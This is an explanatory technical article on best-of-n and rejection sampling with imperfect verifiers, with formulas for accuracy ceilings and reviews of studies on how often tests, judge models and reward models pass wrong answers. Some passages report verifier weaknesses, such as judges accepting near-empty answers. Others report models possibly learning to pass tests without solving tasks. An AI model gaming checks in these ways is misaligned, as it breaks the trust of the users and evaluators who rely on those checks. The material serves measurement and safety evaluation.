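# Imperfect verifiers and the limit on gains from best-of-n selection

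## What it means to draw many answers and let a verifier pick one

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because the software running it picks each word partly at random. Repeated sampling uses this variation by drawing many answers to one question and keeping one. The gain depends on whether the batch contains a right answer and whether the person or program choosing can recognise it.

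If a model solves a programming problem in 5% of tries, the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. So about 99.4% of such batches contain at least one working program. But on average 95 of the 100 programs are broken, and someone still has to find one that works. Picking one at random succeeds 5% of the time, the same as a single try.

### The basic terms

The model that writes the candidate answers is the *generator*, and the chance that a single answer is correct is its *single-sample accuracy*, p. *Coverage* is the chance that at least one of n samples is correct. For one problem and independent draws, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^n, and papers usually call it pass@n or pass@k. The *verifier* is whatever accepts, rejects or scores the candidates. It may be a proof checker, a test suite, a second language model acting as a judge, a person, or a reward model, which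 is a model trained on people's preferences to score the quality of answers.

Two numbers describe a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Its *true positive rate*, t, is the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and its *false positive rate*, f, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Users mostly care about *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which depends on the generator as well as on t and f. Suppose a verifier with t = 90% and f = 10% checks the hundred programs above. On average it accepts 4.5 of the five working ones and 9.5 of the ninety-five broken ones, so an accepted program works only about a third of the time. Precision is this low, even with an f of 10%, because wrong answers outnumber right ones nineteen to one.

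Published results can look contradictory if the reader confuses f with precision. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that passed the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and ran them against a much larger hidden test suite. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often, which means precision was lower for those models. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured f on the same released programs and found that it rises with the strength of the model. The HumanEval tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

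Both findings can hold at once. In an invented example, the weak model is right 5% of the time, the strong model is right 90% of the time, and every correct program passes. Of 1,000 programs from the weak model, 50 right ones and about 14 wrong ones pass, so 22% of the passing programs are wrong. Of 1,000 from the strong model, 900 right ones and 31 wrong ones pass, so only 3% are wrong. The weak model's mistakes are easier to catch, but it makes far more of them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 12 benchmarks, where judge models detected errors from weak generators more easily than errors from strong ones.

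A user can turn a batch into one answer in several ways. *Best-of-n* draws n answers and returns the one the verifier scores highest. *Rejection sampling* draws answers one at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts. As the number of draws grows, its accuracy approaches a *ceiling* determined by p, t and f. *Majority voting* returns the most common final answer, so it needs no separate verifier. Voting can succeed even when p is well below one half, as long as the errors are spread across many different answers. When p = 5%, however, it works only if each wrong answer comes up less than 5% of the time. It is also of little use for tasks like programming, where two answers are rarely identical.

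### How often different verifiers pass wrong answers

Proof checkers accept the fewest wrong answers. In Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable mathematics, a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, meaning verifiers with f = 0. This is very nearly right, but a kernel bug fixed in July 2026 allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any theorem accepted, even a false one (Lean, 2026).

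The larger problem lies outside the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that the kernel checks a proof against a given statement and offers no protection if the user wrote down a false one. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or contradictory assumptions. The variants overlap, so these counts do not give an error rate. A correct proof of a mistranslated statement is still a false positive for anyone who wanted the original problem solved.

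Next are test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and miss any fault that those inputs do not trigger. On HumanEval, f ranges from 1.5% to 31% with the same fixed set of tests, so it depends on whose mistakes the tests have to catch as well as on the tests themselves.

Judge models accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Iyengar pooled the verdicts of eight judge models and found that a randomly chosen judge accepts 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, lists another judge on the same benchmark with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Some judges also accept answers with no content. The survey reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases produce an average false positive rate of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's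 o1. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than wrong answers from the others.

Reward models are harder to categorize because they give scores, and the user chooses the cutoff for accepting an answer. In a test that *Checking the Checkers* cites, one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a generator's natural mistakes.

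Human judgement ranks last, but its place is the least certain, because an expert with time to check may well outdo a judge model while a hurried reader may do worse than one. A programmer who runs the code is using a test, but someone who can only read it has to go by how it looks. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a wrong answer can have. *UQ* (2025) describes a project that put unsolved questions to models, filtered the answers with an automatic validator and then asked domain experts or the people who had first posed the questions to check them. On its hardest subset, four answers passed the validator. The experts checked three of them, and all three were wrong. A common fault in the project was a reference to a work that does not exist, which the validator failed to catch but a person with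 a library catalogue can find in a minute.

### Large Language Monkeys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured both coverage and selection. They drew 10,000 answers per problem on four tasks, mainly from the Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters: 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder ones from MATH, 130 problems in Lean, and 140 competition programming problems from CodeContests. In the fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, a model has to repair real faults in open-source software. They stopped at 250 attempts per fault because each attempt is a long exchange with a code-editing tool.

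Suppose c of the N stored answers to a problem are correct. The chance that a random subset of n answers contains no correct answer is C(N − c, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Brown and colleagues subtracted this chance from 1 and averaged the result over the problems, which gives an unbiased estimate of coverage at any n up to N.

Coverage rose on every task, though not for every model. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. On CodeContests, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1%, but no Pythia model solved a single problem in 10,000 tries. On MATH, the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. Some of that 57% may be luck, since only the final answer counted and a model with 10,000 tries can guess a short number. As a partial check, Brown and colleagues read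 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers from the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct and judged over 90% of them sound.

Coverage curves are often nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of n. Brown and colleagues modeled them as log(coverage) ≈ a·n^b, with constants a and b fitted to each curve. The fit was good for most tasks but loose for the Lean problems. Coverage climbs this slowly even though, for any one problem, the chance that all n answers are wrong, (1 − p)^n, shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slow climb to the spread of difficulty across problems. A benchmark contains many problems with a tiny p, and these are solved one by one as n grows.

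The coverage formula 1 − (1 − p)^n holds for one problem at a time, and using an average p for problems of varying difficulty gives far too high a number. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time, so if every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Iyengar uses each problem's own solve rate and calculates 61%. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

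On the three tasks with automatic checkers, Brown and colleagues counted a pass as a success, so coverage and final score were the same. Errors in the tests therefore affect those figures. They found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same code, although leaving those problems out did not change the trend. They also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one such solution failed.

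For GSM8K and MATH, which have no such checker, the study compared three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three improved at first and then flattened out at around 100 samples. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of the three methods was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

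Iyengar reanalyzed the released samples and found the same pattern, with majority voting on MATH staying near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. The 43% and 41.41% figures for selection need not conflict, because 41.41% is for the method that gained most, which may not be the one that scored highest.

The plateau is expected for voting, because more samples only make it more certain which answer is most common, and a rare correct answer stays rare. A reward model could in principle spot the rare answer, but it is least likely to succeed on the problems where coverage is still growing, since correct samples there may be one in a hundred or fewer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives evidence for this. Human experts re-marked answers that an automatic verifier had passed, and the more attempts a problem had needed before an answer passed, the more likely that answer was to be wrong.

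The 2024 study used models and a reward model that are now old, and it found its plateau with three particular selectors. Better selectors narrow the gap. In Iyengar's analysis, Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, picks a correct answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judge models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, selection with the same Weaver scores reaches only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% that a single call to a judge achieves. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports gains in best-of-n selection on long tasks, including tool use and writing code, when the judge gives finer-grained scores, repeats its evaluation and assesses separate criteria one by one. The share of coverage that a user can turn into correct selections therefore varies a good deal with the verifier and the subject.

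This matters for AI safety because evaluators often have to judge whether a model could help somebody carry out a harmful task, and a low score on single tries doesn't rule that out. A model that fails nineteen times in twenty may still be useful to a person who can recognize a correct answer. With 100 tries, a person succeeds 99.4% of the time if they never misjudge an answer, 5% of the time if they choose blindly, and less than that if plausible wrong answers attract them. The single-try score is the same in all three cases, so an evaluator making an inability argument, the part of a safety case which claims that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm, also has to estimate how well such a person could pick.

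## Calculating the ceiling for a pass/fail verifier

On a single task, a user applies rejection sampling with a verifier that can only accept or reject, and gives up after n tries if nothing passes. The chance that this user submits a correct answer depends only on p, t, f and n.

### The formula

A single sample can pass in two ways. The generator may write a correct answer, with probability p, which the verifier then accepts with probability t. Or it may write a wrong answer, with probability 1 − p, which the verifier accepts with probability f. The total chance of acceptance, s, is therefore

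s = pt + (1 − p)f

For the user to submit a correct answer on try k, the verifier has to reject the first k − 1 samples, which happens with probability (1 − s)^(k − 1). Sample k then has to be both correct and accepted, which happens with probability pt. Adding up these chances for every k from 1 to n gives a geometric series, whose sum is

success after n samples = (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The factor on the right is the chance that at least one of the n samples passes, and it climbs towards 1 as n grows. The factor pt/s is the precision, and it does not contain n. More samples make it more certain that something will pass, but they do nothing to make the thing that passes more likely to be right. Precision is therefore the ceiling. (For a verifier that gives scores, the limit is the precision of the highest score that occurs, as *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves.)

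The same formula covers a user who draws all n answers at once and picks at random among those that pass. Iyengar proves this by giving every answer a random arrival time. Picking at random is then the same as taking the accepted answer that arrived first, and since arrival times are independent of correctness, the calculation above still applies. Drawing one answer at a time takes fewer samples on average, though, because the user can stop at the first pass. With no limit on tries, it takes 1/s samples on average, a measure that *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses to compare selection methods.

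### A worked example

Suppose a model solves a programming task in 5% of tries (p = 0.05), and a test suite passes 90% of correct programs (t = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). A program is correct and passes with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. It is wrong and passes with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The total probability of passing is s = 0.0925, so the ceiling is 0.045/0.0925, or 48.6%. More than half of the programs that pass are wrong, even though the tests reject 95% of wrong programs.

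With ten samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9075^10, or 62%. Since 48.6% of passing programs are correct, the chance of selecting a correct program is about 30%. The table compares this test suite with a better one that passes only one in 200 wrong programs.

| Samples (n) | Coverage | Success with f = 0.05 | Success with f = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
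| 2 | 9.8% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 30.2% | 36.2% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 41.7% | 57.9% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 48.3% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 48.6% | 89.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 48.6% | 90.5% |

With f = 0.05, success reaches 95% of its ceiling after 31 samples, so even a thousand more can add only the remaining 5%. The better tests let fewer wrong programs through, so it takes more samples to get a pass, and success takes 59 samples to reach 95% of its ceiling.

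The top rows of the table are nearly identical, so a small trial can be misleading. With one sample, success is pt, whatever f is. A wrong program that passes doesn't lower the success rate, because the alternative was to submit nothing. False positives start to hurt when a wrong program passes before a correct one is tested, which takes several draws. Iyengar proves that success is at most n(1 − p)f below that of a verifier with the same t and no false positives. For the better tests at n = 10, this bound is 4.75 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is only 0.7.

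So a trial with two samples per task would show 8.6% for one test suite and 8.8% for the other. Even with 1,000 such tasks, the standard error is about 0.9 points, which is too large to distinguish a ceiling of 49% from one of 90%. It is much better to collect some accepted answers, check them carefully and estimate the precision directly. Extending the curve by eye is no safer with verifiers that give scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such a verifier's results up to a given budget are compatible with accuracy either becoming perfect or falling to zero at larger budgets.

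### The odds form

Odds make the ceiling easier to calculate and to understand. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Dividing the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, pt, by the chance that it is wrong and accepted, (1 − p)f, gives

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × t/f

This is Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The odds that an answer is correct before checking are p/(1 − p). A pass multiplies them by t/f, which is how many times more likely the verifier is to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. In the example, t/f is 18, so a pass turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 18 to 19, which is again a probability of 48.6%. With the better tests, t/f is 180, so a pass gives odds of 180 to 19, or 90.5%.

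If t equals f, a pass carries no information about whether an answer is correct, and the ceiling is p. If f is larger than t, the verifier passes wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, and the ceiling is lower than p.

The formula can also be used to find how accurate a verifier must be to reach a given ceiling. A ceiling of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, this requires t/f = 171, so with t = 0.9 the tests can pass at most about one in 190 wrong programs. For a ceiling of 99%, the limit is about one in 2,100. A weaker generator needs a verifier with a higher t/f to reach the same ceiling. If the model solved the task only once in 200 tries, the original tests would give odds of 18 to 199, a ceiling of about 8%. More sampling would still produce correct programs, but the tests could not distinguish them from the much larger number of wrong programs that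 also pass.

### Missed correct answers

When f = 0, the ceiling is 100% for any t above zero, and rejecting correct answers only makes the search longer. In the example, the search takes 22 samples on average if t = 0.9, and 200 if t = 0.1. Stroebl and colleagues regard false negatives as a lesser problem for proof checkers because the user can keep sampling until the checker accepts a correct proof.

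When f is above zero, false negatives lower the ceiling, because the odds depend on the ratio t/f. Tests with t = 0.1 and f = 0.05 have a ceiling of 9.5%. But once t is reasonably high, raising it further gains little. Going from t = 0.9 to t = 1 lifts the ceiling in the example from 48.6% to 51.3%, while halving f lifts it to 65.5%. The true positive rate can't go above 1, so raising t from 0.9 can improve the odds by at most a ninth, whereas lowering f toward zero can improve them without limit.

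The exception is a verifier that rejects every correct answer to a task. Then t = 0, the ceiling is zero, and anything that passes is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues say it is unclear whether this happens in practice, but their own data preparation suggests that it does. They used MBPP+, a set of simple Python tasks with extended tests, and dropped 28 tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was comparison code that raised errors on large numbers. Some of those programs were very likely correct, so a user who relied on the extended tests would probably have had t = 0 on at least some of these tasks, and drawing more samples would not have helped.

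### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the samples are independent. They are if the user sends the same prompt in a new conversation each time, but not if the model revises its earlier attempts. The formula also assumes that p, t and f are the same for every sample, which is reasonable within one task but usually false across tasks.

Finally, it counts submitting nothing as a failure. With very few samples, this can make checking worse than not checking. In the example, a user who generates one program gets a working one 5% of the time without checking and 4.5% of the time with it. Iyengar found a larger loss with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. With one attempt per fault, the agent's success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a judge model filtered the attempts at a fixed cutoff, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there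 was no second attempt. The user could submit a rejected answer instead of nothing, but beyond the first few samples this helps little, because only about 0.6% of the rejected programs in the example work.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The ceiling for a whole benchmark is the average of its tasks' ceilings, each calculated with that task's own rates. Putting the average p into the formula gives too high an answer, as it does with coverage.

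Suppose the 5% in the example is an average, and the model solves half of the tasks 10% of the time and the other half never. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 on every task, the ceiling is 66.7% on the solvable tasks and zero on the rest, so the average ceiling is 33.3% instead of 48.6%. If t and f are constant and t exceeds f, using the average p always overestimates the ceiling when p varies between tasks. This is because the ceiling rises steeply while p is small and then flattens, so tasks with a low p reduce the average ceiling more than tasks with a high p raise it.

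An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Hou drew 32 answers from a small language model for each of 512 GSM8K questions and selected answers with an exact grader whose verdicts were reversed at random at a chosen rate. Reversing 10% of verdicts gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The model's average single-sample accuracy was 20.9%. With p = 0.209, the formula gives 70.4% for 10% reversals, but Hou measured 53.1%. For 30% reversals, it gives 38.1%, against a measured 28.7%. Even with a perfect grader, where the formula gives 99.9%, selection reached only 77.2%, because for more than a fifth of the questions none of the 32 answers was right. The formula and the measurement agree only at 50% reversals, where the verdicts are random and selection scored 21.1%. At that rate the ceiling on each question is p, so averaging p first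 introduces no error.

Unequal difficulty also helps explain why late acceptances are less trustworthy. A user rarely knows p, so each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. If the rates for a task were known, an answer that passed on the hundredth try would be as likely to be right as one that passed on the first. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, using rates from Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, in which 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87) and 42% are hard (p = 0.13). The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so the ceiling is 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it is 97%.

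*Mining or Synthesis?* derives a rule of thumb from this. If it takes N tries to get an answer that passes, a rough guess for s is 1/N. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong is (1 − p)f/s, which is about N × f when p is small. With f = 0.005, an answer that took 100 tries is wrong about half the time. A single pass is weak evidence about s, so the result is more a warning sign than an estimate.

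The verifier's error rates also change with difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, judge models accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems. The judges tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the candidate, and on hard problems their solution was often wrong. In the hard set, 39.1% of mistaken rejections contained this kind of error. So t tends to be lowest on tasks where p is already low.

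Ignoring such links can badly distort a forecast. On GPQA, Iyengar measured the gain, with 64 samples, from judging each answer by a majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call. The actual gain was 4.8 percentage points. The forecast was 10.0 points using judge error rates pooled over all tasks, and 4.6 points using rates measured separately for each task.

### When a weaker model can never catch up

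A user may have to choose between one unchecked answer from a strong model and many checked answers from a weak one. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if the strong model's single-sample accuracy is higher than the weak model's precision after checking, the weak model can't catch up, however many samples are drawn. More samples only raise its success rate towards that precision, which is its ceiling.

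In the example, the ceiling is 48.6%. A strong model that is right 40% of the time falls behind once the user draws 18 samples from the weak model, but one that is right 50% of the time stays ahead however many samples the user draws. With the better tests (f = 0.005), the weak model overtakes the 50% model at 16 samples. The result therefore depends on the verifier as well as the model, and a better verifier can change it.

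When Stroebl and colleagues held passing programs to stricter tests, several weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that two Llama-3 models and a DeepSeek model, which all did worse than GPT-4o on every task when each model had one attempt, overtook GPT-4o's single attempt when given enough attempts. Both results are sound, but Brown and colleagues measured coverage, which by definition excludes false positives. The Stroebl result is more relevant to a user who wants working software, because the tests available for choosing a program are rarely as thorough as its eventual use.

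If the strong model's answers also go through the verifier, both models have accuracy ceilings. The gap between those ceilings is often narrower than the gap in single-sample accuracy, because the verifier rejects a smaller share of the strong model's wrong answers. In *Variation in Verification*, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, a pass would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 3.1 for the weaker model and by only 1.2 for the stronger one.

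The same study measured how this affects accuracy on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. The larger of two Gemma-2 models led the smaller by 10.3 percentage points before checking, and by 2.5 points among the answers that GPT-4o accepted as correct. Drawing more accepted answers would not be expected to close the remaining gap, because this measure already averages over all of them.

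## Deciding how many samples to draw when wrong answers do harm

The success formula scores both a wrong answer and no answer as zero, so an extra try can never lower the score. Most users care about the difference. A task without a program goes back to a human programmer, but a program with a hidden fault may damage a customer's records. If wrong answers do more harm than missing ones, the best number of samples may be small, or even zero.

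### The break-even precision

Suppose an accepted correct answer is worth 1, an accepted wrong answer is worth −c, and no answer is worth 0. The unit is the benefit of one correct answer, so c = 4 means that one wrong answer cancels out four correct ones. If the precision is P, an accepted answer is worth P − (1 − P)c on average, which is positive only if

P > c/(1 + c)

So the precision has to exceed 50% if c = 1, 80% if c = 4 and 90% if c = 9. In odds the rule is simpler, because a precision of c/(1 + c) is the same as odds of c to 1. Sampling pays on a task only if

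p/(1 − p) × t/f > c

The left side is the odds at the ceiling, so sampling loses value once the penalty per error, c, exceeds those odds. In the earlier example, the model solves a task in 5% of tries. If the tests pass 5% of wrong programs, the odds are 18 to 19, and sampling loses value when c is above about 0.95. If the tests pass 0.5% of wrong programs, the odds are 180 to 19, and sampling adds value until c reaches about 9.5.

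The number of samples makes no difference to this rule. Try n + 1 takes place only if the verifier rejected the first n samples, which happens with probability (1 − s)^n, where s is the chance that a single sample passes. The value of allowing one more try is therefore

value(n + 1) − value(n) = (1 − s)^n × [pt − c(1 − p)f]

The bracket is the average gain from a single draw and does not depend on n, so the best n on a single task is either unlimited or zero. If the bracket is positive, every further draw adds value, and the user should keep drawing until an answer passes. If it is negative, every draw loses value, including the first.

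Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, derives the same result with a cost for generating and checking each sample. This cost is subtracted from the bracketed term, so it can turn a gain into a loss, but the best n is still either unlimited or zero. With the better tests and c = 4, the bracketed term is 0.045 − 0.019 = 0.026, so sampling is worthwhile as long as each sample costs less than 2.6% of the value of a correct program.

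Emadi also gives an example in which a verifier that looks good is slightly too weak. The model is right 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and an error carries a penalty of 5. The verifier's precision is 81.8%, below the 83.3% that the rule requires. Each extra try raises the chance of ending up with a correct answer but lowers the expected value, even without counting the computation used.

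Leaving a task unanswered can also do harm. If the penalty for doing so is d, the required precision falls to (c − d)/(1 + c). In an exam that penalises a blank as heavily as a wrong answer, d equals c and the required precision is zero, so candidates should always guess. Many benchmarks likewise give zero for both wrong and missing answers, so a system scores higher by returning more answers, however unreliable the extra ones are.

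### Why a mix of tasks has a finite best number

A user usually has many tasks of unknown difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of them 50% of the time and the other half 0.5% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and returning a wrong one has a value of −4. By the odds rule, sampling is worthwhile on a task only if p is above one in six. The user would do best to sample without limit on the easy tasks and skip the hard ones, for a mean value of 0.38 per task. A user who can't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones has to set one limit for all of them.

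| Tries allowed (n) | Value per easy task | Value per hard task | Mean value | Share wrong among answers accepted on the last try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.194 | 0.103 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.590 | −0.377 | 0.106 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.680 | −0.551 | 0.065 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.723 | −0.715 | 0.004 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.743 | −0.869 | −0.063 | 58% |
| No limit | 0.762 | −3.543 | −1.391 | – |

The mean value peaks at two tries. Easy tasks gain most of their value on the first try, when more than half of them get a passing program. Hard tasks lose value slowly and steadily, because each new wrong program has a 5% chance of passing. Hard tasks supply 9% of the programs accepted on the first try and 62% of those accepted on the fifth.

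The break-even rule still works here if the user applies it to each try separately. With c = 4, a try adds value as long as less than 20% of the programs accepted on that try are wrong. The share is 19.6% on the second try, just under the limit, and 30% on the third. The combined precision of all returned programs is a poor guide. If the user allows four tries, 19.9% of all returned programs are wrong, which still looks acceptable, but the third and fourth tries have cancelled nearly all the value that the first two added.

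The best limit on the number of tries depends on c, the harm done by a wrong answer. For the same tasks, it is four tries if c = 1, three if c = 2 and one if c = 6. If c is above about 6.8, it is best not to try at all. If c is below about 0.1, trying is worthwhile even on the hard tasks, and there is no limit.

A mix of difficulties doesn't guarantee a finite best n when c is larger, because the false positive rate f also varies between tasks. Iyengar ran model-written programs for CodeContests against the public tests that come with each problem, then against the full set. On most problems the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. If f is zero, a program that passes on the hundredth try is correct, and the only downside of the long search is the computation it used. Late acceptances do harm on tasks where the model is nearly always wrong and the tests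 accept some of its wrong programs.

The human marking in *Mining or Synthesis?* shows how quickly precision can fall. Among mathematics problems that needed two attempts to produce an accepted answer, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. The share rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Under the break-even rule, a user with c = 2 can tolerate only error rates below 33%, so they should stop after the second attempt. With c = 1, continuing to the eighth attempt is still just worthwhile.

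To apply the rule, the user needs an accurate estimate of these shares, and judge models may not provide one. Two judge models checked accepted answers in the same study. For problems that needed five to eight attempts, one put the share of wrong answers at 24% and the other at 13%. A user who believed the lower figure would keep late answers even if an error did six times as much harm as a correct answer did good, and by the human marking, those answers would then do far more harm than good overall.

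### The experiment on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl and colleagues used real programs to measure the effect of harm from wrong answers. Their study first appeared in 2024, was revised in March 2026, and was then included in ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as verifiers and the larger hidden test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which programs were correct.

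In one task, the model had to return the positive numbers from a list, and one program also converted them to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended hidden tests, which included decimals. The researchers read ten such false positives and found other programs that mishandled empty lists or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The generators ranged from small open models to GPT-4o and included the Llama-3.1, Code Llama and Command families. The study used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 for most models on MBPP. For Command Light, a weak model, the researchers drew 1,000 programs per HumanEval task because many tasks had no passing program. They removed tasks on which the two test suites contradicted each other or the extended suite seemed broken, which left 150 tasks from HumanEval and 321 from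 MBPP.

#### Models that cannot catch up

Across model families, the share of passing programs that were correct rose almost linearly with a model's single-sample accuracy. As a result, several weaker models had accuracy ceilings below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy.

Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and weak models fell further behind on those tasks. Better tests for those tasks would raise the weak models' ceilings, so the result applies to particular pairs of models and tests.

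There is also some uncertainty about the weakest models, because a task's precision is unknown if no program passes. Even after 1,000 samples, Command Light had no passing program on a substantial share of tasks. Stroebl and colleagues bounded the answer by assuming either that every future pass on those tasks would be correct or that every one would be wrong.

#### The best number of tries

For the experiment on penalties for wrong answers, the researchers took 200 programs per HumanEval task and allowed between 1 and 200 tries. The first program to pass scored 1 if it was correct and −c if it was wrong, and a task with no passing program scored 0. They averaged the scores over 1,000 random orderings of the programs and tested penalties (c) of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

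With c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. When c was high enough, the best limit was zero. For GPT-4o, the curves were nearly flat, so extra attempts made little difference. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten.

The explanation is the same as in the two-task example, because HumanEval tasks tend to be either easy or hard for a given model. In Stroebl and colleagues' two-type model, with rates from Llama-3.1-8B, the best limit is three tries if c = 0.7, two if c = 1 and one if c = 2. If c is above about 5, it is best to draw no samples. When they fitted the model to their other generators, the best number was zero for almost all of them at c = 10.

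The best limit is not five for every model. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose sharply with the number of tries. It rose much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, so their best limit was much higher, especially when wrong answers did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference.

#### Code quality

Stroebl and colleagues also asked whether false positives are worse in ways that tests don't measure. They told the models to follow one of four style rules: two ways of writing names, a comment on every line, or limits on the length of lines and functions. For each rule, they drew 50 programs per HumanEval task from each model. For every model and every rule, programs that passed only the original tests broke the rule more often than programs that passed both test suites.

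This gives a user another reason to set c high, since untidy code makes a hidden fault harder to find later. It is weak evidence for using style as a second verifier, because the style rules are superficial and a difference in averages doesn't show that anyone could spot a faulty program by its formatting.

#### How far the results carry

Stroebl and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes the extended tests. If those tests still miss faults, the real precision is lower than reported, and the researchers expect the real gap between weak and strong models to be wider. But the extended tests can also fail programs that some users would accept. For example, the description of one task doesn't specify how to handle an empty list, and the tests reject a program that raises an error instead of returning an empty list. The researchers expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models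 alike, but they did not test this.

Stroebl and colleagues list several other limitations. They studied only programming. They used the benchmarks' standard prompts, and different wording might change how often wrong programs pass. They did not check whether the models had seen the original tests in training, which could teach a model to pass those tests without solving the task. They also did not try repairing programs after they passed, or sampling in ways that produce more varied programs. People wrote the tests, and the setup ensured that the verifiers rejected no correct programs. Tests written by a model might reject some, which they think could widen the gap.

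Users most lack a realistic value for c, the harm done by a hidden bug. The researchers tried a range of values but had no data on this harm from real projects. The same sampling limit could be too low for a throwaway script and too high for security software.

The models are also old, so the best sample limits for Llama-3.1 or Code Llama can't be used to choose a limit for a 2026 model. The mechanism applies to any generator and verifier for which the answers accepted only after many samples come mainly from tasks where precision is low. A stronger generator makes some hard tasks easy but leaves others hard.

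### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

Passing programs are more often wrong when they come from weaker models, but wrong programs pass more often when they come from stronger models. This distinction is easy to miss because the two studies behind these findings use "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues use it for 1 minus the precision, which is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that pass, but still presents the result as a replication.

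Iyengar's result is very consistent across benchmarks. The rank correlation between accuracy and f, where 1 means identical orderings, is 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. Three generators on CodeContests follow the same order.

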